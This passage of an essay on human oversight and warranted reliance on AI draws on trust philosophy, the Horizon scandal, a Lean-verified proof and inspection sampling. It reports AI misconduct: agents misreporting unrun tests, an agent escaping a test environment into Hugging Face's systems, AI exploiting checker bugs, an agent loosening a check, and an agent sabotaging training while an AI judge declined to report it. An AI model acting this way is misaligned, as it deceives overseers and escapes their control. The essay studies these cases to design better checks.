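Green would require an agency to explain in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, why one is appropriate for the decision at all. The agency would also have to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, from experiments if necessary. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the example, a trial would have revealed the 20 per cent catch rate before anyone lost benefits.

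Laux largely agrees but sees a difficulty with values. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a written justification may make the answer seem more certain than it is. Timing is also a problem, because a trial with fresh, attentive reviewers shows how well people oversee the system in their first week, while the agency will depend on how well they do it months later.

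### Elish: who takes the blame

After an accident, the reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the system and the company behind it. The blame falls on the person nearest to the accident, who often had little control over what went wrong. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's cases, many people blamed the operators, but a misleading light in the control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

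A later accident partly fits the idea. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut its test car crews from two people to one. Prosecutors did not criminally charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

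The driver could have watched the road and braked. But Uber designed the job, and psychologists had known for decades that people do it badly. One way to tell whether someone is being blamed fairly or used as a crumple zone is to ask whether most people in the same position would also have failed. When six in seven paid testers approve a dangerous command, punishing the reviewer who was on duty will do little to prevent the next accident.

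The AI Act puts its duties and fines on companies and public bodies, which gives an employee like the loan officer some protection. Liability law could work differently. Laux notes that a draft EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission has since withdrawn, appeared not to apply where a human overseer intervened between the AI's output and the damage. Under such a rule, a company could make it harder for victims to claim compensation by adding a human reviewer.

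### Laux: six ways to build in distrust

Laux wants to design institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies make trust possible by building distrust into their institutions. People can more readily risk trusting a government when elections can remove it and independent courts can overrule it. Laux adapts this into six principles, mainly for public bodies, meant to deal with overseers who lack skill or have bad incentives. The principles cover overseers who help make a decision, like the loan officer, and those who correct it afterwards, like an appeals panel.

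*Justification* requires an institution to show that its overseers are competent. Laux takes up Green's demand for evidence here and would also test how incentives and motivation affect the overseers' work.

*Periodical mandates* limit how long an auditor can work for the same developer, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. But a new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill.

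*Collective decisions* spread a judgement over several people, as a jury does, which makes it harder for one corrupt member to decide the outcome. Groups can also be more accurate if their members make different mistakes. Laux thinks the two-person rule for biometric matches would need a third person to gain this accuracy. If each person is wrong a fifth of the time, two who must both agree will confirm 4 per cent of false matches but reject 36 per cent of true ones. A majority of three would get about 10 per cent of each wrong. These figures assume that people make errors independently, and Laux warns that real groups sometimes amplify their members' mistakes.

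*Limited competence of institutions* means that no single body should have legal power over all the oversight. Laux wants several auditing bodies with similar technical skill to check each other, and suggests that competition between them might help. Competition could also backfire if developers choose the auditor, as the false pollution reports in Gujarat suggest.

*Justiciability and accountability* let the people affected complain, appeal or sue. Appeals are valuable partly because the people who bring them have a strong reason to look for the error. Laux's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which in 2022 restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed from Facebook. Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers liable for intentional or negligent failures. Elish's argument is a reason for caution, because the loan officer could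 be held liable for mistakes caused by a workload that the bank set.

*Transparency* covers the oversight as well as the AI. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was involved, so an institution can benefit from a reviewer who does nothing. The institution should therefore disclose whether the human involvement is real, whether the overseers use AI, and how well they did in tests.

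### The price of distrust

All this takes time and money. If the benefits agency's reviewers spend five minutes on each of its 10,000 claims a year, one reviewer per claim takes about 830 hours. A panel of three takes 2,500 hours, and the difference is roughly a year's work for one person. The agency might prevent more wrongful refusals by spending that time fixing the algorithm. Laux acknowledges that the principles conflict, and expects them to improve incentives more reliably than skill.

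Distrust can also become a routine. The agency may copy last year's justification and change the date, the panel may always agree with whoever speaks first, and the auditors may rotate but use the same checklist. Each principle is then satisfied only on paper, as in the rituals Power found in audits. A loan officer may also become less careful, as members of a team do, knowing that a panel, an auditor and an appeals body can check her decision later.

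An institution can save staff time by using the most labor-intensive safeguards only where an error would do most harm. If the agency sent only the 500 claims with the most at stake to a panel of three, it would need about 83 extra hours instead of nearly 1,700. Keeping safeguards from becoming routine is harder, but some are less prone to it than others. An agency can reuse a written justification indefinitely, whereas a new test of how many errors its reviewers catch may show that they miss many. Laux wants the technical standards under the AI Act to make institutions disclose how well their overseers perform, which would require the bank to find out whether its loan officer still reads the files.

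## What makes reliance on an unchecked system warranted

If a bank publishes how many errors its loan officer catches, applicants have to trust the figure because they can't repeat the test. Relying on it may still be sensible, though philosophers disagree about what makes it so. One influential answer starts from the fact that experts also depend on work they haven't checked.

### Believing what others have checked

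Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with the many things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine looking into any one of them, but not all. He argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's word that her irregular heartbeat is harmless has no evidence about her heart, only about the cardiologist. If she asks other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, she depends on them too. Hardwig thought such a chain of dependence is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

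Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group of 40 people then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

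Hardwig also remarked that bias matters less among peers than between an expert and a layperson, because biased colleagues "will be found out". The physicists had reason to expect this. One of the 99 authors thought that another group would get considerably better results within three years, so a serious mistake would probably have come to light. The same trust would be much harder to justify in a field where nobody repeats anyone else's measurements, so Hardwig's argument does not justify believing whatever experts say.

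### Does trust need evidence first?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing her. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes both sides. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what they are told if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it, and Richard Foley takes a similar view. One motive for this view is that nobody seems to have enough personal experience to establish that other people are generally reliable. Reductionists hold that trust in what others say must rest on ordinary evidence about them. Goldman does not fully side with the reductionists, but he thinks they may be able to answer the objection about personal experience. A small child can see that a speaker who mentions the cat is looking at the cat, so she could learn early that people usually talk about things they are in a position to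 know.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests passed. Burge's principle allows the engineer to believe this until she has a reason to doubt it, while a reductionist would first want to know how often such reports have been true. The two views differ less once she learns something about the agent. Goldman imagines a man listening with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener may well be entitled to believe the descriptions, but not after he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. An engineer who learns that her agent sometimes reports tests it never ran is in the same position, and on either view she would need more evidence before believing its next report.

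The dispute therefore matters most to someone who knows nothing about the agent. Believing the agent by default seems riskier for her than believing a colleague. The child learned that people tend to talk about what they have seen, but an agent can describe a test run that never happened as fluently as a real one.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, whether they have a stake in the answer, and how often they have been right before.

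The arguments are the hardest to use because a novice can't judge most of them, though she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that polish and quick replies are poor signs of expertise. They are even poorer signs in a language model, which can reply quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right.

Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an evaluator endorses 90 per cent of sound AI systems and 30 per cent of unsound ones. A reader who thought a system equally likely to be sound or unsound should be 75 per cent confident that it is sound after one endorsement. If a second, equally accurate evaluator examines the evidence separately and agrees, the reader should be 90 per cent confident. If the second evaluator just repeats the first, the reader's confidence should stay at 75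 per cent. Goldman showed that a second evaluator who copies only some of the time also adds no support, as long as she is just as likely to copy a wrong opinion as a right one.

A conflict of interest is often easier for a novice to discover than a technical mistake. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions. Part of the gap could reflect which drugs each group chose to study, but a reader who knew only that a drug company had funded a study would still have reason for caution.

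Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true can therefore convince people who don't understand her methods. Some of a coding agent's claims can also be checked later. If it says a change will make a page load faster, the engineer can time the page the next morning. But she may never find out whether it was right to say that the change creates no security hole, so a long record of making pages faster is not much evidence that its code is secure.

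### Trusting without asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will come through. A climber trusts her rope this way, and people trust their phone calendars. Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention have to do this, because they could never get anything done if they questioned everything they used. But it makes them vulnerable when they trust the wrong thing. On this account, the engineer trusts her agent by the tenth week, even though it is software.

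If trusting something means not questioning whether it works, the person who trusts it is badly placed to notice when it fails. A climber doesn't examine her rope halfway up a cliff. Her trust is reasonable because she examined it that morning, or because the manufacturer tests its ropes and would recall a faulty batch. Unquestioning trust can therefore be warranted, but only if somebody checks the trusted object or system at some point.

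The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), that a society should try to place trust in those who deserve it, not simply increase trust. She has since said that this means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a given task. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it lets her return them, no questions asked, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. By her standard, the fact that Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts doesn't show whether the agent deserves that much trust.

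O'Neill's principle for deciding where to place trust is hard to follow when people can't tell whether a system is trustworthy and its developer might change it overnight.

### Would anyone find out in time?

A more practical test is whether the people who rely on a system would find out in time if it became unreliable. They need some evidence that it works now and some reason to think they would stop relying on it if it no longer worked. If two companies use equally good agents but only one would notice if its agent got worse, only that company's reliance is warranted.

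Whether a problem is caught "in time" depends on how much damage the system can do before anyone notices. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and an update makes one in 50 of them bad, at a cost of $500 each. The company loses $2,000 if it notices after one day and $120,000 if it notices after 60 working days. When one bad action could do irreversible harm, something has to stop it before it takes effect. Agents also work fast. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and a monthly audit would have come too late to stop it.

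A system is likely to pass this test if it meets five conditions. The first is that its good record comes from real checks, because approving 10,000 actions without reviewing them provides no evidence that they were good.

Someone must also be both able to detect a failure and motivated to look for one. Often one person has the ability and another has the motive. The engineer could recognise a bad command, but she is in a hurry. A colleague whose files have vanished badly wants to know why, but he can't read the agent's logs.

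At least some of the people who look for faults in the system should be independent of the company that produced it. The company has a reason to play down its own faults, and its tests may miss the same problems its designers missed.

The people who rely on the system then have to hear about any faults that are found and be willing to act on them, because a fault known only to a help desk still endangers everyone else who uses the system.

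Finally, the system should be working in conditions like those in which people tested it. The engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating their trials had a good record only for the earlier, less autonomous version.

Strength in one condition may not make up for weakness in another. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody notices a fault within a month, a 90 per cent chance that she reports it and a 10 per cent chance that anyone acts on the report. Users will be protected only 8 per cent of the time. If the company hires more testers and raises the chance of noticing to 99 per cent, users will still be protected only 9 per cent of the time.

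An outsider can learn a good deal about these conditions from who found past failures, how long it took to find them and what the producer did next. A system may have no publicly known faults because it is excellent or because there is no way for its faults to become known.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading one line every ten seconds, a person would need nearly 24 working years to finish. There was no ordinary paper to read instead, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked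 in Lean*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its mathematical library, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this without reading it because of the way Lean works. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the checking. The other parts of Lean help people write proofs. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, nobody has to trust those other parts, Claude or Anthropic. Mathematicians still rely on the kernel without having fully checked it, but it is a small program that many experts have examined.

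The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A formal statement that is easier to prove than the real one would be worse, because an AI could prove it and appear to have solved the problem. Buzzard adds that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

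People therefore have to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.

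Dozens of outsiders also compiled the code and produced the same exported proof, which several checking programs in different programming languages accepted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo and publishes a log of the problems that came up and the scripts, so that anyone can repeat the check.

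The checks were not completely independent of the producer. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run them, and so did Sutherland, the MIT mathematician behind *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude also wrote one of the checking programs, under close human supervision. This would be worrying if no other checks existed, but the programmer Chris Bailey wrote another checker, nanoda, which anyone who distrusts Claude can run without its help.

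The best reason to rely on Lean may be how its users and developers responded to a failure four months earlier. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but it exploited a bug that led Lean's kernel to accept it. On 28 July, another user, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later, and within days their chief architect, de Moura, published a full account, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers then used a security-focused AI system to look for more bugs, fixed the ones it found, and later added four more checkers to Lean.

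That episode also showed how an AI can defeat a second check. A week-old version of nanoda had accepted the false proof too, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the bug. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one in 1,000 random bad proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But an AI that is trying to get a proof accepted can search for one that both checkers will accept.

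The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the test easily. Many people outside Anthropic can look for an error, and finding one would make them famous. They would announce it, as Gopinathan did. Until someone found the error, the main harm would be wasted work by mathematicians who had built on the result.

People should be more careful about what else they conclude from a Lean check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may provide no evidence about the written version, because the AI can change the argument as it translates. They report that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match its written one. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right, but it matters to anyone who wants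 to learn from the written argument. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide to the Riemann proof, but the 265-page draft still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove, so the kernel's check doesn't cover the guide.

Statements also vary in how easy they are to read. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The kernel is just as reliable here, but people have less reason to be sure what it has verified.

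### Horizon

In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. Self-employed contractors called subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay them, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

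A fault at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015 shows how this could happen. The screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The person pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same fault had affected dozens of branches since 2010.

The subpostmasters had good reason to look for such faults, but they could not see the data they needed. Many later recalled that when they rang the helpline, staff told them nobody else was having the problem. Fujitsu's engineers could see the data and knew about some of the faults, but their employer was selling the system. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor.

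In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that if the bug became widely known, it could cause branches to lose confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. That autumn a court sent Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster, to prison for theft after a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution.

The law made faults even harder to expose, because from 2000 courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This presumption resembles the default that Burge defends, applied to a machine. Burge's default gives way to stronger evidence, but Misra couldn't get that evidence because the organisations accusing her held it. Believing by default is dangerous when the people who need to challenge the belief can't obtain the evidence against it.

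Horizon's track record was also misleading. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they hoped to avoid a theft charge or prison. Each plea looked like a case in which Horizon had correctly detected a crime, although no one had established that any money was missing.

A system can have a low error rate overall and a very high one among the people accused on its evidence. Suppose 10,000 branches submit monthly accounts, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000. The system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts produce another 80 shortfalls, then 60 per cent of the branches under suspicion have done nothing wrong.

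The Post Office could have seen the warning signs without understanding the software. People who had never met were reporting the same experience, which is the kind of independent agreement that Goldman thinks should count. The helpline told each caller that she was the only one, which prevented callers from discovering that they agreed. It took until 2019 for a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, to rule that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024, by which time some of the people convicted had died.

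### Is trust the wrong attitude to a machine?

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to trust an AI. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports the argument that genuine trust is a relation between people, who can recognise and betray one another. A driver may be angry when her car breaks down, but the car has not betrayed her. On this view, people only rely on machines, and calling AI "trustworthy" is a mistake or even a marketing ploy.

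They may be right about the word "trust", but changing it wouldn't solve the problem. The test concerns reliance, so it applies to an AI system whether or not anyone can trust it. Nguyen's account is useful here too, because people do stop questioning their tools, and it's just as important to know when they should stop, whatever we call it. The engineer also depends on the people at the company that built her agent, and they can betray her. If we say that she only relies on software, we could overlook how much she trusts its developer.

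### Can accountability take the place of checking?

Institutions trust their employees partly because they can punish them. DeBardeleben argues that this basis for trust does not work for AI. A scientist who loosens a check so that a failed simulation appears to succeed knows that doing so could end her career. An AI agent told to finish the simulation might loosen the same check, but it has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people around it. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

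One reply is that nobody punishes an autopilot, and the law holds companies responsible for the machines they make and use. DeBardeleben partly agrees but points out that liability takes effect after the damage, unless it has led the company to set up controls that work beforehand. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. Adding another model may not be enough, because it can have the same faults as the first. In a simulated experiment by Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

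Accountability matters, but it seems to matter less than whether anyone would discover an error or wrongdoing. Claude had nothing to lose if its proof was wrong, but mathematicians could still rely on the proof because they could check it. The Post Office held subpostmasters accountable for every penny, but this didn't make the accounts correct. Fujitsu's engineers and the Post Office's managers also had careers to lose. The threat of punishment deters people only if they expect somebody to discover what they did, so even for people, accountability can't replace detection. DeBardeleben's asymmetry is a good reason to demand better detection for agents, because the threat of punishment won't make up for gaps in detection.

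### When distrust helps

Paaßen and colleagues think some distrust is healthy. They imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using an AI system's predictions of illness. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer can reasonably distrust it because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. They also note that people can trust and distrust the same system, for example by trusting it only with the tasks it was trained for. Human overseers need at least enough distrust to expect that the system might fail.

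Distrust has drawbacks, though. Paaßen and colleagues cite research in which a distrustful mindset made people better at spotting false information but also more likely to reject true information. They accept that distrust could delay useful systems, and that many people lack the knowledge to distrust well or the power to act on their distrust. They think the delay is often worth it because companies and governments have so often used AI in harmful ways.

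Horizon supports their point about power. Many subpostmasters rightly distrusted the system for years, but they could not prove it was faulty or stop using it. Paaßen and colleagues use Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people choose to take, and danger, which comes from outside. The Post Office took a risk by relying on Horizon, which put the subpostmasters in danger. An organisation in that position may have little wish to find out that its system is wrong, because the errors harm other people. The test should therefore also cover whether those people could discover a failure and whether anyone would have to listen to them.

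Distrust is most useful when it is somebody's job and the organisation has to respond to what that person finds. Lean's developers treated the July bug as a reason to support more people who could find bugs. The Post Office also hired outside investigators, the forensic accounting firm Second Sight, in 2012. The firm reported problems with Horizon and with how the Post Office investigated shortfalls, and the Post Office ended its contract in 2015.

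## Inspection methods that keep reliance tied to evidence

Even someone whose job is to distrust an AI system can't check everything it does. Factories, airports and hospitals have long had the same problem, so they inspect random samples, plant known faults to test their inspectors, and follow up cases to see what the inspectors missed. Organisations that use AI can borrow these methods to notice in time that a system has become unreliable.

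### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a company picks 300 of its agent's actions at random, checks them thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's error rate is p, each action is fine with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n actions in a sample are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean sample becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the limit is where

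(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). For 300 checks, the limit is 1 per cent.

The rule assumes that checks never miss a bad action. If they catch only a share d of bad actions, each check has a p × d chance of finding one. The sample then limits p × d to 3/n, so the limit on the error rate p is 3/(n × d). The last row of the table sets d to 13.6 per cent, the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's trial.

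| Share of bad actions a check catches | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 3 million |
| 50% | 2% | 6 million |
| 13.6% | about 7% | about 22 million |

At two minutes each, 300 checks take ten hours. Three million take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's working time.

A clean sample of 300 actions sets the same 1 per cent limit on the rate of bad actions whether the agent has taken ten thousand actions or ten million, so sampling stays practical as the work grows. But 1 per cent of ten million is 100,000 bad actions, which may be more than the company can accept.

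The rule also fails if anyone interferes with the sample. A reviewer who picks the actions that look quickest to read learns little about the rest. If she finds one fault in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and her manager may be tempted to call the sample unlucky and draw another. An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test of 300 actions, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

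### Earning a lighter inspection

Manufacturers use samples to decide how much to inspect next. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. For example, an inspector might check 125 items from a batch of 2,000 and accept the batch if no more than three are faulty. She would accept about 96 per cent of batches in which 1 per cent of items are faulty, but only about 12 per cent of batches in which 5 per cent are.

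The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) contains a well-known set of rules for changing how strictly inspectors sample. The military has since withdrawn it, but Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* traces the current international standard back to it.

| Change in inspection | What triggers it under the 1989 rules |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
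| Tightened to normal | They accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They accept at least ten batches in a row with few faults in the samples, production is steady, and lighter inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | They reject a batch, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a halt | They reject five batches under tightened inspection; sampling resumes only after someone has taken corrective action |

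The current version, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a further reward for consistently good producers by letting inspectors skip some of their batches at random. In SQC Online's chart of the ISO rules, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a producer earns reduced inspection through a running score, but the triggers for tightening inspection are the same as in 1989.

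These rules make it harder to relax a check than to tighten one. Inspectors must tighten after two bad batches, but after a long good record they may relax only if someone decides they should. The engineer stopped reading her agent's commands without anyone deciding that she should, and no rule required her to start again after a set number of faults.

Continuous sampling suits an agent better than batch sampling because an agent produces a stream of actions. Under another US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors check every item at the start of production. After a set number in a row pass, they check only a randomly chosen fraction. They return to checking every item if they find a fault, production stops for more than three working days, or the product or production conditions change. If the fault is critical, they must also inspect everything made since the last good item they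 checked.

Suppose a company checks its agent's first 300 actions and then one in 20. If the agent gets worse, an average of 19 bad actions will get through before a check catches one. If checks catch only half of the bad actions they cover, 39 will get through. In general, the first bad action the company catches is on average number 1/(f × d), where f is the share of actions it checks and d is the share of bad actions that the checks catch among those they cover. The error rate affects how long it takes to reach this number, but not the number itself. The company can therefore choose f based on how many bad actions it can afford. At $500 each, 19 would cost $9,500.

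The company should keep separate records for different kinds of work. The 1989 rules require each batch to be of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions, and inspectors apply the switching rules separately to minor, major and critical defects. If an agent has listed files correctly 10,000 times, that is not a reason to inspect its changes to the customer database less.

Sampling an agent's actions differs from sampling a factory's output in two ways. A buyer can hold a batch in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, but an agent's command may already have run. Sampling from the log therefore suits reversible actions. The incentives also differ. ISO's 1999 edition describes the purpose of sampling as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier. Sampling puts no such pressure on an agent, and it puts pressure on the developer only if customers can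 refuse to pay or go elsewhere.

### Planting faults to test the checker

A sample in which inspectors find no faults is hard to interpret unless we know what share of faults they catch. Airports measure this catch rate by planting fake threats, a method called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the machine shows her at once whether the image was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

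*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, screeners passed 79 per cent of the covert tests, but they caught a larger share of the planted images. Planted faults can therefore show which reviewers are better or whether a team is getting worse, but they can also overstate how many real faults reviewers catch.

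One or two planted faults give little evidence of an individual's skill. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener to tell stronger and weaker screeners apart with moderate reliability. They recommend a stricter standard of reliability before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took about 160 to 320 images. The number of images needed rose over the four years because most screeners came to score above 90 per cent, leaving little difference between them. The screeners may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of the images each year.

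Planted faults may also help people catch real ones, but this is less certain. In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and gave feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised hardly any more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked mainly by making people expect targets more often. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. If a company plants only commands that delete folders, it might therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a command that leaks a password.

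A T that appears in one display out of ten is also far more common than a bomb in hand luggage. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without planted images, so their data can't show whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons.

Planted faults also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They tested 83 screeners and estimated that without such badly aligned images the miss rate at one airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. But they warn that screeners who learn to look for flaws in the picture might miss a real bomb, because its image would not have those flaws.

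A company could plant faults in an agent's permission prompts in much the same way. It would copy them from real incidents and make sure that approving one runs nothing, as the vendor did in Anthropic's trial. The airport planted images in 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, an engineer who sees 200 prompts a day would see about six planted faults a day and 100 in three and a half weeks. Planting this many would normally inflate her catch rate, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. But if the company never stops planting them, they become part of her ordinary work, and she may stay more alert to real faults of the same kind.

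Her score then helps us interpret the sampling results. If she catches 50 of 100 planted faults, her true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. If we assume the lower figure and she finds no faults in 300 checks, we can put the agent's error rate below 2.5 per cent. That limit is still too low if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones, as they were at the airport.

### Counting what the checkers missed

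Some errors come to light without anyone looking for them. If radiologists miss a cancer on a mammogram, it may grow and be diagnosed before the woman's next screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. The number of interval cancers roughly measures how many cancers screening misses, although some were too small to see at the time of the mammogram or had not yet begun.

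The Swedish MASAI trial used this measure to test whether AI could take over part of a human check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence that hospitals could do without radiologists.

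| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

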